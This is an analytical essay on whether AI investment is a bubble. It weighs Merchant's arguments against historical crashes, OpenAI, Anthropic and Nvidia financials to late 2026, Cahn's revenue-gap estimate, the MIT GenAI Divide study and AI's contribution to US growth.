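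The dot-com boom shows that recognizing a bubble gives little indication of when it will burst. Goldfarb and Kirsch treat the 1995 share offering of Netscape, which made an early web browser, as the event that drew investors to the internet. The Nasdaq, an American share index heavy with technology companies, closed that day at 1,005. It peaked at 5,132 four and a half years later, then lost 77 percent. Even near the bottom, at 1,185, it was above its 1995 close, so someone who had correctly spotted a bubble that day and sold everything would have done worse than someone who held on through the crash.

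### Foolish bets and bad ones

Some economists think investors in a new technology can lose fortunes without being foolish. According to one leading theory, from 2009, investors will pay high prices for shares in a small new industry because it puts little of anyone's wealth at risk. As the whole economy gets ready to adopt the technology, the risk spreads to everyone. Investors then want a higher return for bearing it, and prices fall. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) found that the theory's basic version produces a bubble only if the date of the decision to adopt is fixed in advance. When companies can adopt at the best moment for them, bubbles aren't a natural result. The paper also found no evidence of the mechanism in the dot-com data. That removes one rival to Goldfarb and Kirsch's account, though it doesn't show that novices were to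 blame.

The dispute matters less for Merchant than it seems. He defines a bubble by whether a technology earns back what people invest in it, so a sensible bet that fails counts as much as a foolish one. But Goldfarb's score concerns a different question, the chance that share prices will soar and collapse, and none of its four factors measures what AI companies earn or spend.

The investor Paul Kedrosky told the journalist Derek Thompson in 2026 that AI is probably one of the five largest capital-spending bubbles in history, and compared it to canals, railroads and fiber-optic cable. His argument is closer to Merchant's definition and doesn't depend on novice investors. He thinks the trouble comes from building too much, which large, experienced companies can do with their own money.

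Merchant's most dramatic figures are the falls after 1929, of 97 percent in radio shares and 96 percent in aviation shares. Goldfarb and Kirsch give prices for the radio company RCA that match the radio figure. A share cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at the peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. But during the Great Crash, the Dow Jones index of large American companies also lost 89 percent. An investor with $100 in radio shares at the peak ended up with about $3, and one with $100 in the Dow ended up with about $11. Radio shares did worse, but most of their loss came from a collapse that hit nearly everything, so their fall is a poor guide to how far AI shares would fall by themselves.

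Radio and aviation both became major industries. Railways did too, after the British railway mania of the 1840s ruined many investors. Odlyzko notes that rail traffic kept growing despite the investors' distress. Similarly, the economist Jared Bernstein told Krugman in a conversation that AI was "probably a bubble" but might still transform productivity.

A crash can set a technology back, though. After the London crash, Parliament passed a law that slowed the spread of electric light, and much of the city stayed dark into the 1890s, when Paris and New York were already lit. An industry's success may also come too late for the people who invested in it. Even counting dividends, RCA's shares didn't return to their 1929 level until the 1960s, and by then the company made most of its money from television.

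## Have spending, revenue and valuations since then borne him out?

Companies still spend far more on AI than they earn from it, and the gap in dollars is much larger than when Merchant published his AI Now report in December 2024. But the leading AI companies' revenue has since grown much faster than spending on chips, and one of them, Anthropic, now comes close to covering its costs. Merchant's account gave readers little reason to expect this.

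### His 2024 figures, two years later

Merchant measured the boom mainly by OpenAI's revenue and valuation and by Nvidia's market value, which had risen from $418 billion in 2022 to more than $3 trillion. Annualized revenue in the table is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year.

| | 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $3.4 billion | about $50 billion |
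| OpenAI's valuation | $157 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue | $0.85 billion (forecast for year-end) | about $68 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue in one quarter | $35 billion | $116 billion |

OpenAI's revenue figure is for the end of November and comes from *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the funding round that the valuation is from. Anthropic's figure in the table is four times the third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion given in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

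Annualized revenue figures are easy to misread. Merchant wrote that Anthropic was on track to make $850 million in 2024, but his source forecast the annualized rate it would reach by the end of that year. Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. The press put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $68 billion in August and $50 billion in October because the August figure included the partners' share, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*.

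In 2024 investors valued OpenAI at 46 times its annualized revenue, and now they value it at 25 times. Its valuation has therefore risen more slowly than its revenue, which we wouldn't expect if enthusiasm alone were driving it. Investors are still counting on a lot of growth at the lower multiple, but OpenAI's growth may have stalled. It told investors that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. Two months later the figure was about the same, though the company had expected it to be nearly 20 percent higher. OpenAI has also cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

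Investors were keener on Anthropic. In *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, Stan (2026) reports that the company raised roughly $81 billion on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows. In *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, Constantin (2026) reports that the shares opened at a price that valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed about 13 percent below the opening price.

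Nvidia's market value, by contrast, fell by nearly $1.4 trillion between its October record and November 6, according to Puri (2026), in *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. That is more than three times what the company was worth in 2022. Nvidia still reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 25, double the year before, and $65.3 billion of that was profit. On December 4 its shares fell almost 8 percent more after a report that it would probably file its accounts late. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, is reportedly looking into possible accounting issues at the company.

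### How much are they losing?

Published figures for OpenAI's 2025 loss differ widely. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* gives $21 billion, while Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, gives about $38.5 billion from audited accounts. The smaller figure equals spending of $34 billion minus revenue of $13 billion, so it looks like the operating loss, and the larger one presumably includes other charges.

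In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, down from $2.50 the quarter before.

Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed from investors using notes that convert into its shares. As the shares rose in value, so did the amount it owed the noteholders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. The operating loss was $693 million on $16.3 billion of revenue, and the business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used. Anthropic also reports an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, but that excludes the shares it pays its staff, which are a cost to its other shareholders.

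### The $600 billion question

The best-known estimate of the gap between spending and revenue, which Merchant cites, is by David Cahn, a partner at Sequoia. In June 2024 Cahn asked how much AI customers would have to pay each year to justify the chips Nvidia was selling. He worked it out in three steps:

1. Nvidia's data-center sales were heading for $150 billion a year.
2. Chips are about half the cost of a data center. Energy, buildings and backup generators make up the rest, so the total cost is $300 billion.
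3. The companies that use this computing power to sell AI need a margin too. If computing takes half of their revenue, they have to bring in $600 billion.

The $600 billion is what all the users of Nvidia's chips would have to earn between them, and OpenAI, with its $3.4 billion, is only one of those users. Meta, for example, uses AI chips to choose which ads to show people, and the return appears in its advertising revenue. Cahn counted other companies too, crediting Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta with $10 billion of AI revenue a year each and several others with $5 billion each, but he still found a shortfall of about $500 billion.

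Nvidia's data-center sales were $107.6 billion last quarter, or $430 billion a year. Doubling that twice gives a new target of about $1.7 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $118 billion a year, or 7 percent of that target. In 2024 their combined revenue was about $4 billion, or 0.7 percent of Cahn's target. Their share of the target has grown tenfold, while the shortfall has grown from just under $600 billion to about $1.6 trillion. Both comparisons are accurate, but they support opposite sides of the argument.

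The real gap is smaller than $1.6 trillion, because that figure leaves out what Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earn from AI. We can't simply add their cloud revenue, though, since some of it is money that OpenAI and Anthropic pay them for computing.

Cahn's margin has turned out to be a good guess. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. So Anthropic already earns enough to meet Cahn's standard on the computing it uses. Much of the shortfall must come from chips that other companies use less profitably or that aren't yet earning anything. Some of the chips Nvidia sold last quarter surely still lack a building or a power connection.

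A weakness of the method is that it compares one year's purchases with one year's revenue, although a chip works for several years. If companies stopped buying chips, they would have years to earn their money back. But Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and each increase in its sales raises the revenue that Cahn's method requires. Cahn's sum is also too low in one respect, because it leaves out chips from Nvidia's competitors, including the ones Google designs for itself.

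### Do they lose money on nearly every query?

Merchant wrote in WIRED that AI companies lose money on nearly every query, which is a stronger claim than that they lose money overall. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, and each answer costs one cent to produce and earns two. The company must sell 100 billion answers to recover the training cost, but it makes money on each one, so it needs more customers. If each answer cost three cents to produce, more customers would increase its losses.

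Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI made money running its models but lost money overall because of training. He had an obvious interest in people believing this. Anthropic's filing is better evidence. In the last quarter of 2025, when Merchant's article was new, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. Two quarters later it took in more than two dollars. If those costs include training, answering queries cost even less, so the average paid query now makes money.

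Merchant may have been right in the sense that most ChatGPT queries, by simple count, probably did lose money. Only about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users were paying in the autumn of 2025, and OpenAI hadn't yet begun showing ads, so free answers cost money to produce and earned nothing. That doesn't show that the paid business was unsound. But OpenAI's recent growth came partly from what Bloomberg called aggressive price cuts, so investors may still be covering part of the cost of what its customers use.

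### What the MIT study measured

In the same article, Merchant cited an MIT study as finding that 95 percent of the firms that adopted generative AI didn't profit from it. NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, published the study, *The GenAI Divide*, in the summer of 2025. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior managers at industry conferences. They didn't choose the companies at random, and they relied on what people told them instead of company accounts.

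The 95 percent figure refers to AI tools built for a particular business task. About 60 percent of the organizations had looked into such tools, 20 percent had run a pilot, and 5 percent had put one into regular use with a measurable effect. Most of the other 95 percent had therefore never run a pilot. Among those that had, about one in four succeeded, which is ordinary for new business software.

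General chatbots did better. Around 40 percent of organizations had deployed them, though they mostly helped individual workers in ways that don't show up in a company's profits. The study also looked for an effect only about six months after a pilot, and the lack of a measurable gain in that time doesn't imply a loss. NANDA also had an interest in the findings, since it develops infrastructure for AI agents and the report recommends tools that learn and remember, as agents are meant to.

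The study does support a more modest claim, that in mid-2025 many companies were paying for AI without being able to show what they got for it. Merchant expected such customers to leave, but at least at Anthropic, the number of business customers worth more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in its filing about a year later. Some of them may be buying out of fear of being left behind, as Merchant suspects, but their renewal decisions will soon test that.

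### Was AI propping up the economy?

Merchant's August 2025 newsletter was titled *The AI bubble is so big it's propping up the US economy (for now)*. Tangermann's *If the AI Bubble Pops, It Could Now Take the Entire Economy* reports that Merchant pointed to the number of AI companies worth more than $1 trillion, a level Apple was the first company to reach, in 2018. As evidence that AI was propping up the economy, Tangermann also cites Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research, who found that capital expenditure on AI (money spent on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips) had added more to US growth so far that year than all consumer spending.

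AI investment can add as much to growth as consumer spending while being a much smaller part of the economy. If consumers spend $20 trillion a year and raise that by 1 percent, while AI investment rises from $300 billion to $500 billion, each adds $200 billion to growth, but consumers still spend about 40 times as much. The economist Jason Furman found that information-processing equipment and software, a category much wider than AI, made up about 4 percent of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. He cautioned that the economy would not necessarily have stood still without the boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries might have grown more.

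Imports weaken the claim further. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports from total spending. If a company buys $10 billion of servers and $7 billion of that goes to factories in Taiwan, investment rises by $10 billion but US GDP rises by only $3 billion. Early in 2026 Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, said AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, mainly for this reason. That is probably at the low end of reasonable estimates, but it shows how much Dutta's comparison depends on leaving out imports.

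The same arithmetic would soften a crash, because much of the lost spending would have gone to factories in Asia, but it wouldn't protect savings. Merchant's claim holds up better if it is about the stock market, since a fall in AI shares makes many American households poorer and they may then spend less. The past month's AI sell-off is a small test of this. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia stock crash* (2026) reports that it pushed the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, into a correction, usually a fall of at least 10 percent.

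### The case for each side now

Both sides agree that Nvidia's sales are enormous. People who think the boom is sound take them as proof of demand, but under Merchant's definition they count as spending that Nvidia's customers have to earn back.

The defenders' better evidence is what people pay to use the models. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and nearly four times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The models also keep getting more capable, which gives customers reasons to buy more. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows the industry closely, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company is already profitable and has spent very little of the money it raised. Its cash flow supports him, but it has an operating loss.

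Defenders of the spending can also point out that the biggest buyers of chips are very profitable. Alphabet earned about $132 billion in 2025, so if its data centers earn less than expected, its shareholders will be worse off but the company will survive. Many of the telecom companies that laid fiber-optic cable in the 1990s had no comparable profits to absorb their losses.

The companies' financial cushion is shrinking, though. In February 2026 Alphabet planned capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, well above its 2025 profit, and Amazon planned about $200 billion. The large cloud companies sold roughly $121 billion of bonds in 2025, more than four times their usual amount, by Bank of America's count. Meta set up a joint venture that borrowed about $27 billion for a data center in Louisiana. Meta owns a fifth of the venture and rents the building, so the debt doesn't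 appear on its balance sheet.

Critics also doubt the reported profits, which depend on how long companies expect their chips to last. A company that buys $60 billion of chips and expects to use them for six years counts $10 billion a year as a cost. If the chips are worth replacing after three years, the true cost is $20 billion a year, and the reported annual profit is $10 billion too high. The investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of overstating profits this way in November 2025. Nvidia now releases better chips about every year, which supports his claim, but owners can still rent out older chips for less demanding work. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five.

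The contracts are probably the critics' best evidence. OpenAI has committed to spend more than $665 billion on chips and data centers, about 13 years of revenue at its present rate. Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, because other companies build most of what it uses. In return it has signed contracts worth $630 billion, and those it can't cancel make up 70 percent of that value.

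Whether Anthropic can afford these contracts depends on how fast it grows. If the $630 billion falls due evenly over five years, it would owe $126 billion a year. To keep computing costs at half of revenue, it would need about $252 billion a year in revenue, nearly four times what it earns now. Its revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, and at that pace it would reach that level in less than a year. At 10 percent a quarter, which would still be fast for most companies, it would take about three and a half years, with payments due throughout.
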